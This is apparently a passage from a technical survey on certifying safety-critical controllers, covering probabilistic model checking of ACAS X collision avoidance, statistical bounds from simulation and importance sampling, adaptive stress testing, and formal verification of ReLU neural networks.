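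Real models have millions of equations, which checkers usually solve by iteration. They set x to 1 on the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly recompute every x(s) from the previous round's values. After n rounds, x(s) is the probability of a failure within n steps. For (4, 2), the first three rounds give 0, 0.1 and 0.19, and the value then stays the same. The same recursion filled the ACAS X table, but here the policy has already chosen the action and the only penalty is 1 for a failure.

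If a chain contains loops, the values may keep rising towards the answer without ever reaching it, so the checker stops at a value that is too low. The error is usually negligible, but it can be large. For example, a machine that fails with probability 10⁻⁷ in each step, and otherwise carries on, is certain to fail eventually, but a solver that stops once no value changes by more than 10⁻⁶ will stop after one round and report a failure probability of 10⁻⁷. Storm can guard against this error with optimistic value iteration, which proposes an upper bound and checks it.

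### What model checking found in ACAS X

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model of an early ACAS X combines the table with the slow-reacting pilot described earlier and an intruder whose vertical speed changes at random every second. Encounters begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, at heights that make a collision likely. They wrote their questions in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probabilities of events over time. P=?[F NMAC] is the query for the probability that an NMAC eventually happens.

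Von Essen and Giannakopoulou first asked how likely an NMAC is when the pilot obeys every advisory immediately. The probability was at most 2.30 × 10⁻⁸. The checker can also produce the most likely sequences of events leading to an NMAC. In one, the ownship starts 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs steeply. It is on course to pass well above the intruder, so ACAS X gives no alert. Then the intruder begins to climb too, and the height difference stops changing. ACAS X tells the pilot to descend just as the intruder's climb begins to slow, and the two aircraft end up within 100 feet of each other. They were encouraged that even the most likely failure required such an elaborate manoeuvre from the intruder.

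The second question was whether ACAS X would stay silent when the probability of an NMAC was above 0.1. A plot of the table suggests that it would. When both aircraft are level and less than 100 feet apart in height, the system is certain to enter such a silent state if about 12 seconds or less remain. However, the probability of entering one is at most 0.3 per cent from any of the encounter's starting states. Checking individual table entries would find the silent region but could not show how rarely aircraft enter it.

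The third question concerned split advisories, in which ACAS X gives an alert, withdraws it and then alerts again. In one example, it issues a climb advisory for two seconds, withdraws it, and orders a descent a second later. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspected that the optimiser's penalties encourage this. In the prototype, a new alert carries the same penalty as a direct switch from climb to descend, but a second without an alert earns a small reward, so the split advisory has a slightly lower net penalty. A PCTL property can describe the whole sequence of advisories, not just the single changes that the optimiser penalised.

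These results apply to a grid model, and their values depend on the grid. The following figures are for the same table, averaged over the starting states.

| Method | Spacing of heights | Probability of an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 50 feet | 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Model checking, with finer vertical speeds too | 10 feet | 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Simulation without a grid, 38.8 million runs | none | 2.48 to 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ (95 per cent confidence) |

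The coarser grid nearly doubles the probability. One likely reason is that interpolation spreads each aircraft's position over neighbouring grid points, so some runs that should miss end up in the NMAC region. The grid's vertical spacing matters most, and in the original table it was 100 feet, the same as the vertical limit for an NMAC. Here the error makes the system look more dangerous than it is, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou point out that the error is not guaranteed to be in this direction.

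The grid spacing can also change which of two tables looks better. They searched for penalties that would improve on the original table and found a new table that did at least as well on every criterion in the model with 50-foot spacing. In the finer model, the new table's NMAC probability was still about 20 per cent lower than the original's, but it gave slightly more alerts. They therefore recommend comparing the final candidates by simulation.

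Genin, Schmidt and colleagues combined the two methods in a similar way in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016). For every state in their model, they computed the probability of near mid-air collisions and of undesirable sequences of advisories, along with the most likely route to each. They then confirmed many observations in more realistic simulations of the full system.

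### An upper bound for a neural network

A neural network accepts any point in a continuous space, so the checker has to divide the space into cells, as in adaptive-mesh checking, and calculate one probability of failure for each. Different points in a cell may get different advice and lead to different next cells. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* assumes whichever of the possible advice and next cells make failure most likely.

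First, a verification tool for neural networks finds a set A(c) that contains every advisory the network could give anywhere in cell c. (A later section explains how such tools work.) Second, the method considers each random outcome i of an advisory a, such as a particular acceleration, and finds the set N(c, a, i) of all cells that the aircraft could then reach from some point in c. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the bound for the cell is

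P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ × (max over c′ in N(c, a, i) of P(c′)).

Cells that overlap the NMAC region have P = 1. The outer maximum selects the most dangerous advisory the network might give, and the inner maximum selects the most dangerous cell the aircraft might enter. The true probability of failure from any point in c therefore can't exceed P(c) if the transition model is right.

Both maxima make the bound loose. In the braking example, suppose one cell contains both (1, 1) and (1, 2). A crash from (1, 2) is certain, so the whole cell gets a bound of 1. The bound for (2, 2) becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, and so does the bound for (4, 2), although the true probability is 0.19. In the aircraft model this happens at each of 40 one-second steps, so the calculation can in effect move the aircraft up to a cell's width closer to a collision every second.

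The remedy is to split cells where the looseness matters. The networks tested each have five hidden layers of 25 units and imitate a table loosely modelled on the vertical logic of ACAS X. In a simplified version, the intruder always descends at about 90 feet per second. The rows below use the same network and transition model and differ only in the division into cells.

| Where the method splits cells | Cells | Time | Bound on NMAC probability |
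|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network's advice changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where the bounds of possible next cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the bounds for possible advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

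The bound was loose mostly because the next cell was uncertain. Splitting cells further according to the network's advice took four times as long and lowered the bound only from 0.0305 to 0.0268.

The calculation for the full model took about ten days on nine processor cores. It showed that the probability of an NMAC is below 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight 40 seconds before losing horizontal separation, and below 0.0605 for any starting vertical speeds and heights in the model. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below.

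These bounds are far higher than von Essen and Giannakopoulou's probabilities, but the two models differ too much for a direct comparison. In the model used here, the ownship responds to each advisory a second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time. Random simulations of the network and ordinary model checking of the original table both gave somewhat lower probabilities, with a similar pattern across starting states. Some of the remaining few per cent therefore probably comes from looseness in the bounds, which more computing time could reduce. The analysis also exposed a programming error in the limits used to generate the network's policy.

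### Larger models and policies trained by reinforcement learning

Finer grids are as computationally demanding here as they are for enumeration. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model has 4.8 million states at the original resolution and 536 million with five times as many divisions in height and in each vertical speed. PRISM, a standard model checker, could load a simplified version at the original resolution but had not begun to solve it after ten minutes, so the researchers wrote their own program. States with t seconds left before the loss of horizontal separation lead only to states with t − 1 seconds left, so the program keeps one second's values in memory instead of 40.

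The general-purpose tool Storm can also reduce computation by merging states that behave identically, which removed 95 per cent of the states in one of Volk and colleagues' examples. The cell method for neural networks needs less computation when the advice is the same across large regions. In the worst case, though, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is unsuitable for a policy that takes camera images as input.

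Fixing the policy before building the model can also make the model smaller, because a single policy may visit only a fraction of the possible states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) demonstrates this with a policy for maintaining three bridges on a shared budget over 20 years. The policy is a neural network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error in a simulated environment. COOL-MC, a tool that connects such policies to Storm, starts at the initial state, runs the network to choose an action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The full decision process has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain that COOL-MC built to check for bridge failures has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the check took 51 seconds.

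This approach needs no bounds on the network's output. COOL-MC evaluates the network at each state separately, so a large network adds little difficulty. However, the states and actions must be discrete, and the policy must depend only on the current state.

The trained policy let at least one bridge fail with probability 3.55 per cent. The full model was still small enough for Storm to compute the lowest failure probability any policy could achieve, which was zero. The failures were therefore due to the policy, not to unavoidable deterioration. Gross then changed the network's input so that the year always indicated the final four years of the plan. The failure probability rose to 7.5 per cent, which suggests that the policy does less maintenance near the end of the plan, when later failures no longer affect its reward. A low failure probability over 20 years would not show what condition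 such a policy leaves the bridges in.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to medical decisions. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) treats the policies of several turn-taking agents as one joint policy, which again produces a single Markov chain.

The share of good decisions is a poor substitute for this calculation. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small networks without training. One task was to drive a taxi that must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of the states but met this requirement with probability 0. An earlier version was optimal in only 37.9 per cent of the states but met the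 requirement with probability 1. The percentages weight every state equally, including states the taxi never visits, whereas one bad action on a route the taxi always takes can be enough to break the requirement.

The same study shows that a certificate covers only the property that was checked. Six networks written for two jobs, without the fuel requirement, all completed both jobs with probability 1. When Gross added a third job, four of the networks completed it with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. Those two made errors in states after the second job, which the original property did not cover. The largest model had 16,496 states, so these experiments do not show that the method works for large problems.

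### How much depends on the assumed probabilities

The computed probability of failure is exact only for the transition probabilities in the model. Badings (2025) notes that classical verification algorithms often rely on a precise mathematical model of the system, but precise probabilities are often unavailable. Gross, for example, constructed the bridges' deterioration rates artificially, so the 3.55 per cent figure describes an invented network of bridges. A later section discusses whether a model's probabilities are right, but model checking can show how much they affect the result.

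One way is to replace each probability with a range and compute the best and worst results. Volk and colleagues do this for a children's board game in which the players must collect all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. If each face may instead have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, the probability of winning can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80. They found that this small change in the die affects the result much more than the players' strategy does. Similarly, if the braking vehicle's brakes fail with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15 per step, the crash probability from (4, 2) lies between about 0.10 and 0.28. A certificate could state the higher figure as an upper bound for the whole range.

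Ranges don't help if the structure of the model is wrong. From (3, 1), the k = 3 vehicle crashes only if its brakes fail three times in a row, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001 if the failures are independent. But if the cause is a broken cable, brakes that fail once will keep failing. If the cable is broken in one run out of ten, the crash probability is 0.1, a hundred times as high, even though the brakes still fail in a tenth of first attempts. The model needs another state variable to record whether the cable is broken, which doubles the number of states.

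## Estimating the failure rate from random simulation

Computing a failure probability exactly requires the probability of every transition, which engineers usually can't specify for a walking robot or a complete avionics system. They may still have a simulator that produces one possible next state at a time, which is enough for statistical certification. A tester draws situations at random from a stated distribution, runs the policy in the simulator, and counts the failures. The policy can be a neural network of any size, or compiled code that the tester isn't allowed to read.

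The number of runs needed to bound the failure rate doesn't depend on the number of states. A hundred runs without a failure give the same bound for the braking vehicle, with its 15 starts, as for a car that steers by camera images. A deterministic grid sweep needs too many runs to be practical once there are more than a few dimensions.

### How many clean runs a bound takes

Let p be the true probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, n clean runs in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

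(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. If the true failure probability is above the limit, n clean runs happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so a tester who follows this rule will rarely certify a policy that bad.

| Clean runs | 95 per cent upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 |
| 1 million | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
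| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

For confidence 1 − β, the limit on the failure rate after n runs is about ln(1/β)/n. Making the limit ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9999 per cent at the same limit takes only 4.6 times as many.

A simulator that completes a thousand runs per second can finish three billion runs in 35 days, but that many tests with real vehicles would be infeasible. Katz and colleagues put the mid-air collision rate for jet transport at about one in 650 million flight hours. To show from flights alone that a new system is at least that safe, airlines would need about two billion flight hours without a collision, which is 26 years of the world's jet traffic at its present volume.

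### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the upper limit is the largest p for which k or fewer failures would still have probability β. That is the p that solves

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = β, with the sum running from j = 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. With k = 0 this is the earlier formula again. In 1,000 runs, a single failure raises the 95 per cent limit from 0.0030 to 0.0047, and ten failures raise it to 0.017. A lower limit follows in the same way, from the smallest p for which k or more failures would still be plausible. For a two-sided 95 per cent interval, the tester allows an error of 0.025 at each end.

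The plain estimate k/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). From (4, 2), the k = 3 vehicle with unreliable brakes crashes with probability 0.19, a value already known exactly. A tester who had only the simulator and made 1,000 runs would have a standard error of

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012,

and so would usually see between 166 and 214 crashes. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

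For rare failures, the relative error is more informative. It is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen. From (3, 1), the same vehicle crashes with probability 0.001, so a thousand runs produce one crash on average, and more than a third of the time they produce none. A relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 crashes, or 100,000 runs. Van Beek (2021), in *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, used the same rule of thumb of 100 rare events to choose 10,000 runs for each simulated encounter. That is enough if the probability of an NMAC is at least about 1 per cent.

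### Why the runs have to be fresh

All these formulas assume that the policy was fixed before the runs were drawn. Suppose a policy crashes in 5 of 300 runs, and its developers retrain it on the same 300 runs until it passes them all. They can't then claim a limit of 3/300, or 0.01, because a policy that had memorised a safe response to each of the 300 situations and acted at random everywhere else would also pass.

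Drawing new runs after each retraining removes this problem but leaves a smaller one. Suppose the developers try up to 20 versions in turn, testing each on 300 new runs, and every version has a true failure probability of 0.01. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The developers would stop at that version and report 95 per cent confidence. They can correct for this by dividing the permitted error probability among the attempts. With 20 attempts, each test may wrongly pass a bad policy with probability 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which only doubles the number of runs per test.

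Real collision avoidance systems face the same difficulty in a less obvious form. Designers repeatedly simulate the system and adjust the penalties in the optimisation. Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, points out that this tunes the design to the simulation's assumptions and may bias it. New random encounters from the same simulator wouldn't reveal such a bias, so Stroeve asks for a sufficiently independent evaluation method when authorities decide on approval.

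### Encounter models and risk ratios

Aviation has used this kind of statistical evidence longer than any other field covered here. Kuchar (2005) described the process that the international community considered necessary for certifying collision avoidance on unmanned aircraft. The central part of that process is a statistically valid estimate of performance from simulations of millions of encounters.

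Simulating ordinary flights would waste nearly all the computing time, because aircraft seldom come close to each other. Analysts therefore split the rate into two factors:

NMACs per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × probability that an encounter becomes an NMAC.

They take the first factor from radar data and simulate only the second. An encounter model generates the situations. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, uses a version in which one network of conditional probabilities generates the positions and speeds of the two aircraft at their closest point, and a second network generates the pilots' manoeuvres from one second to the next. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview* introduces a family of these models and requires them to use operational flight data and to vary with region, airspace class and altitude.

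The simulator then flies each encounter twice, with and without the collision avoidance system. The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system / probability of an NMAC without it.

Lee and colleagues report risk ratios from 1.5 million encounters in which both aircraft carried the same system. The ratio was 0.008 for TCAS and 0.0028 for a prototype of ACAS X. This means that out of 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen with no system, about eight would still happen with TCAS and about three with the prototype. The prototype also had a lower alert rate, 0.42 compared with 0.51 for TCAS.

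A ratio is easier to estimate credibly than a rate. If the model generates every kind of encounter twice as often as it really happens, the error cancels. But the ratio combines the NMACs a system prevents with those it causes. If a system prevents 995 of 1,000 NMACs and causes three in encounters that would have ended harmlessly, its risk ratio is 0.008. A reader can't tell from the ratio that the system caused three of the eight remaining NMACs, as in the "do not climb" case that Jeannin and colleagues found.

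The relative error of the estimate also grows as the system improves. To test ACAS Xr, another version for unmanned aircraft, Wu generated about 7 million encounters between cargo drones and other traffic. One set of 1.1 million encounters contained 379 NMACs, which gives a relative error of about 5 per cent. A system that prevented 99 per cent of them would leave about four, raising the relative error to about 50 per cent.

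The largest exercise of this kind in the present literature is the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, wrote for the EU's aviation safety regulator. Its encounter model drew on more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. Where TCAS had issued an advisory, analysts removed the advisory's effect from the data so that the model would generate the flight paths of aircraft without a collision avoidance system. In the encounters used to measure safety, the aircraft always pass within 500 feet horizontally, so only vertical separation can prevent an NMAC. By concentrating on close encounters, the simulations represented about 30 billion flight hours, or 400 years of the world's jet traffic.

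EUROCONTROL estimated that ACAS Xa improved safety over TCAS by 16 to 24 per cent when pilots follow their advisories, and by about 47 per cent when one of the two pilots doesn't. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 per cent fewer advisories that tell a pilot to manoeuvre. But TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft were equipped. The analysts aimed for 95 per cent confidence in each comparison and sometimes ran out of computing resources before reaching it, though many results passed 99 per cent.

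The gain was much larger in the earlier American figures, with 65 per cent fewer NMACs with ACAS X than with TCAS. The two studies used different versions of ACAS X and different encounter models, and a risk ratio depends on both.

It also depends on how much of the uncertainty the simulator draws at random. Validation studies have mostly flown each encounter once, with a standard pilot who responds after five seconds, and corrected for altimeter errors afterwards. When Stroeve instead drew sensor errors and pilot behaviour at random within each run, the estimated NMAC probabilities often came out higher. Pilot performance affected the results far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. A confidence limit allows for the luck of the draw, but it can't allow for something that the simulator never varies. (Whether simulators and distributions are faithful is the subject of a later section.)

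### Sampling dangerous runs more often

A tester can save a lot of time by making failures more common in the simulator than they really are. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that the probabilities from such an accelerated test may be misleading. Importance sampling corrects them by weighting each run.

Let P(x) be the real probability of run x and Q(x) its probability in the accelerated simulator. Let f(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n accelerated runs is

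p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

This gives the right answer on average, because a run that turns up ten times too often counts a tenth as much. In symbols, Σ Q(x) w(x) f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p.

The k = 3 vehicle at (3, 1) crashes only if its brakes fail three times in a row. If the tester makes the brakes fail half the time instead of a tenth of the time, one run in eight crashes, and each crash has a weight of (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008. The expected estimate is 0.008/8 = 0.001, the true probability. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.00008, compared with 0.001 for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 143 times as many runs to reach the same standard error.

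However, a bad choice of Q can make a wrong estimate look precise. Suppose the tester makes the brakes fail every time and starts the vehicle at (5, 1). It speeds up to (3, 2), the brakes fail, it reaches (1, 2), they fail again, and it hits the wall. Every run is the same and has weight 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the estimate is 0.01 with no spread. The true probability is 0.109. The vehicle also crashes from (1, 2) when its brakes work, and it sometimes crashes after the first braking attempt succeeds, but the accelerated simulator never generates those runs.

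Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by mixing. They take a share α of their runs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the original distribution. Every possible failure can then still turn up, and no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With bounded weights they can prove an upper limit, not just an estimate. With confidence 1 − β,

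p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample. If the tester has found the dangerous region accurately, V is small and the limit lies close to the estimate.

Their first trial involved a car that must brake behind another. They took a set of supposedly safe starting states, calculated for a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and tested it with brakes that manage only 3. About 0.8 per cent of starts in the set led to a collision, nearly all of them close to the set's edge. The gap between the limit on the failure rate and its true value shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs. With plain sampling it shrank roughly as 1/√n, so making the gap ten times smaller took a hundred times as many runs.

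The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors and a 12-dimensional state. The true failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs and 99.9999 per cent confidence, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 0.0138 and plain sampling gave 0.0143. Some failures fell outside the region where the researchers expected them, but the importance sampling limit was still valid because the runs from the original distribution covered those failures. Failures were also not very rare, at more than 1 per cent of runs, so a million plain runs already measure their probability well.

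### Searching for likely failures

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing does the second. It looks for the run that reaches the unsafe set and has the highest value of

Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ),

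the product of the probabilities of its steps. Lee and colleagues turned this into a game for a search algorithm. At each second of an encounter, the algorithm chooses the random seed that determines what the pilots do next. It receives the logarithm of that step's probability as a reward, so the run with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. A run that ends without an NMAC receives a large penalty, which is smaller the closer the aircraft came. The algorithm remembers which choices paid off and explores more runs that begin the same way.

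The search needs no access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues ran it on the official compiled code of an ACAS X prototype, and it found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 per cent of the two-aircraft encounters they analysed and 25 per cent of the three-aircraft ones. It found far more NMACs than random sampling in the same computing time.

In one of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft cross in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot responds. That pilot then begins the climb from below the other aircraft instead of above it. ACAS X orders a reversal, but the pilots cannot react to the new advisories in time. In one of the three-aircraft cases, all three receive instructions to fly at the same vertical rate, so they converge without gaining separation. This happens because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and the messages between pairs can conflict. The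 developers already knew of this problem, and the TCAS team was also working on it.

The 18 per cent is the share of encounters in which the search found some way to produce an NMAC. That way could be very improbable, so the figure is not a failure rate. An unsuccessful search is also inconclusive. As Lee and colleagues say, either the search was too short or no NMAC was possible from that start, and the result doesn't show which. Adaptive stress testing therefore finds faults but, unlike plain sampling and importance sampling with bounded weights, gives no upper limit on p. It helped the ACAS X programme by showing designers what to repair. The later paper *Adaptive Stress Testing* also describes a differential search that compares ACAS X with TCAS under the same conditions.

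### Retraining until the policy passes

When a policy fails a statistical test, the failed runs can be used for further training. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) describes a training method that does this. The method first optimises a neural network on a small set of simulated scenarios, then tests it on newly drawn ones. It adds any failures to the training set and repeats the process until a test finds none.

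The optimiser is an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the network's weights, runs the altered networks in the simulator, and shifts the weights in the direction that scored best. The final policy is certified, with 99 per cent confidence, to break a safety constraint or score below a declared minimum in at most 1 per cent of runs.

This loop repeats the test, which can undermine the confidence level. Each test uses new scenarios, which deals with the larger problem, but the proof that the certificate is correct covers only the final test. In practice the margin seems wide enough. A single test at these levels needs 459 runs without a failure, and the researchers report well over 1,000. A policy that fails 1 per cent of the time passes 1,000 runs with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the test could be repeated about 200 times before the total risk of a wrong certificate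 reached 1 per cent.

The researchers tested the method on simulated walking robots that are standard in reinforcement learning research. The hardest is a humanoid that must run without falling. Their policy for it had a certified minimum score of 12,240, while the best average score they found for a rival method was 11,888. On a four-legged robot called Ant, their certified minimum was 6,505 and the best rival averaged 10,133. They write that the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but this goes beyond the certificate, which allows a fall in one run in a hundred.

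They also tested 25 ready-made policies for these robots from a public library, checking only that the robot stayed out of its unsafe states. Nineteen failed. The test is strict because a single bad run fails it. A policy that falls in one run out of 1,000 on average satisfies the 1 per cent limit, yet it would fail a test of 1,000 runs 63 per cent of the time. The result shows that most of these policies sometimes fall, but not that they fall in more than 1 per cent of runs.

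Testing and retraining the humanoid policy took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one core. The rival methods took between 5 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

### A larger region with a weaker guarantee

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses the same loop to find how large a set of starting states a policy can handle. It studies a cart that balances a pole, with a four-dimensional state, and a quadrotor, with a twelve-dimensional state.

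They began with a region that control theory certifies. They approximated the plant by a linear model, where the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and the action, and gave it a linear controller. They could then calculate an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of states, that the linear system never leaves once inside. Next, they trained a neural network to handle starting states drawn uniformly from this ellipsoid. Whenever the network passed the statistical test, they lengthened one axis of the ellipsoid and trained again. If no network passed on the larger region, they went back to the last network that had passed and stopped lengthening that axis.

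The final region was 6.14 times as large as the certified one for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. Most of the difference between these factors comes from the number of dimensions, which is four for the cart and twelve for the quadrotor. If the factors measure volume, which the method tries to maximise, both correspond to axes about 57 per cent longer on average, since 1.57⁴ ≈ 6.1 and 1.57¹² ≈ 224.

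Four policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse on the larger regions, breaking a constraint in 7 to 20 per cent of runs with the cart and 15 to 54 per cent with the quadrotor. On real hardware, two versions of the new policy flew the quadrotor through waypoints while a powerful fan blew at it, but the linear controller failed. The version trained with sensor and motor noise flew more smoothly than the one trained without it.

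The two kinds of region carry very different guarantees.

| | Certified region | Statistically verified region |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Linear | Neural network |
| Plant | Linear approximation, without disturbances | Nonlinear simulator |
| Starts covered | All | All but at most 1 per cent of random draws |
| Duration | Unlimited | A fixed number of steps |
| Certainty | Mathematical proof | 99 per cent confidence |

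The researchers covered the larger region by giving up the proof and the claims about every starting state and unlimited time. This let them use a more realistic plant and a better controller. Neither guarantee implies the other, and the linear controller's failure in front of the fan shows that a proof may be of little use once the plant differs from its model.

For the policy trained without noise, the permitted 1 per cent is a share of the region's volume. For the quadrotor, that is more than twice the volume of the entire small certified region, so the certificate for the large region would still hold if the policy failed from every start in the small one. A separate test on the small region found no failures, but it also allows a 1 per cent failure rate. The certificate does not show where the failing starts are. If they cluster where real flights often begin, the failure rate in use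 could be many times higher than 1 per cent.

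## Proving what a neural network outputs

Once training ends, a neural network's weights are fixed, and the network is a mathematical function built from multiplication, addition and a few simple nonlinear functions. A claim about its output for every input in a region is therefore a mathematical statement that someone can try to prove or refute. Attempting the proof can expose failures even when the network is too complicated to read.

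Such a proof covers the points a grid would miss, and it holds regardless of how often each input occurs. Unlike the methods described so far, it requires no model of the plant, because it concerns only the network.

To prove a property, a verifier takes a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then searches for an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If it proves that no such counterexample exists, the property holds throughout the region.

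### The networks that replaced the ACAS Xu table

The standard test case is a set of networks that stand in for an ACAS Xu table. ACAS Xu's advice on turns depends on seven variables: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each state, the table scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that dynamic programming produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by dropping states where the scores vary smoothly. The remaining 120 million states have 600 million scores, which still take up more than 2 gigabytes.

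Certified avionics could not hold that much. Getting new aircraft computers certified is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted a version that would fit on existing ones, and they judged that anything under 120 megabytes would do. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. When they trained it in the ordinary way, by minimising the average squared error, it matched the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time, because the two best scores are often close together and a small error can reverse their order. They then increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better, and agreement rose to between 90 and 94 per cent.

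The network took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size. In simulations of millions of encounters, it did better than the table on most measures and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smoothness, because the table's advice jumps from one grid point to the next.

Engineers can compare the network with the table at all 120 million grid points, but this leaves the network's advice between those points unchecked.

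Researchers verify a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. The other five variables are the inputs. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, so the 45 networks together hold about 600,000 numbers, compared with the table's 600 million. The networks suited early verification tools because they are small. They also have a real purpose, and each input has a physical meaning, so people can specify how the networks should behave.

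In 2017, the researchers who built Reluplex, an early verifier, wrote down ten such properties. One is that if the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Another is that if the intruder is a short distance straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, "clear of conflict" doesn't have the lowest score. These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so the second property means that the network always advises a turn in that situation.

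### Splitting into cases

Most of the networks that people verify use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs

relu(z) = max(0, z).

If z is positive, the unit is on and passes z along unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once a verifier fixes each unit as on or off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard algorithms can quickly check whether that formula breaks a linear condition. The difficulty is the number of on/off combinations, which for 300 units is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

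A network with one input and two units is enough to show how verifiers avoid most of this work. Let

y = relu(2x − 1) + relu(1 − 2x), for x between 0 and 1,

and suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. (The true maximum is 1, at either end.)

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. It first treats each unit's output as a free variable and looks for values that satisfy only the linear constraints. Here it might try x = 0.5 with both units outputting 0.8, which gives y = 1.6. But both weighted sums are 0 at x = 0.5, so both outputs should be 0. Reluplex tries to repair such mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

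Suppose Reluplex splits the first unit. If that unit is on, x is at least 0.5, so the second unit outputs 0 and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows a value above 1.5, so Reluplex proves the property without splitting the second unit.

Other constraint solvers save work by learning from failed combinations of cases. NeuralSAT does this with a technique borrowed from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a combination leads to a contradiction, it records which cases caused it and never tries those cases together again.

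### Bounding the output

Another family of methods starts from the range of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. The simplest version uses intervals. For x between 0 and 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −1 and 1. Each unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is sound but doesn't prove that y ≤ 1.5. To reach 2, both units would have to be at their maximum for the same x, but the first peaks at x = 1 and the second at x = 0. The intervals can't rule this case out because they don't record how each unit's output depends on x.

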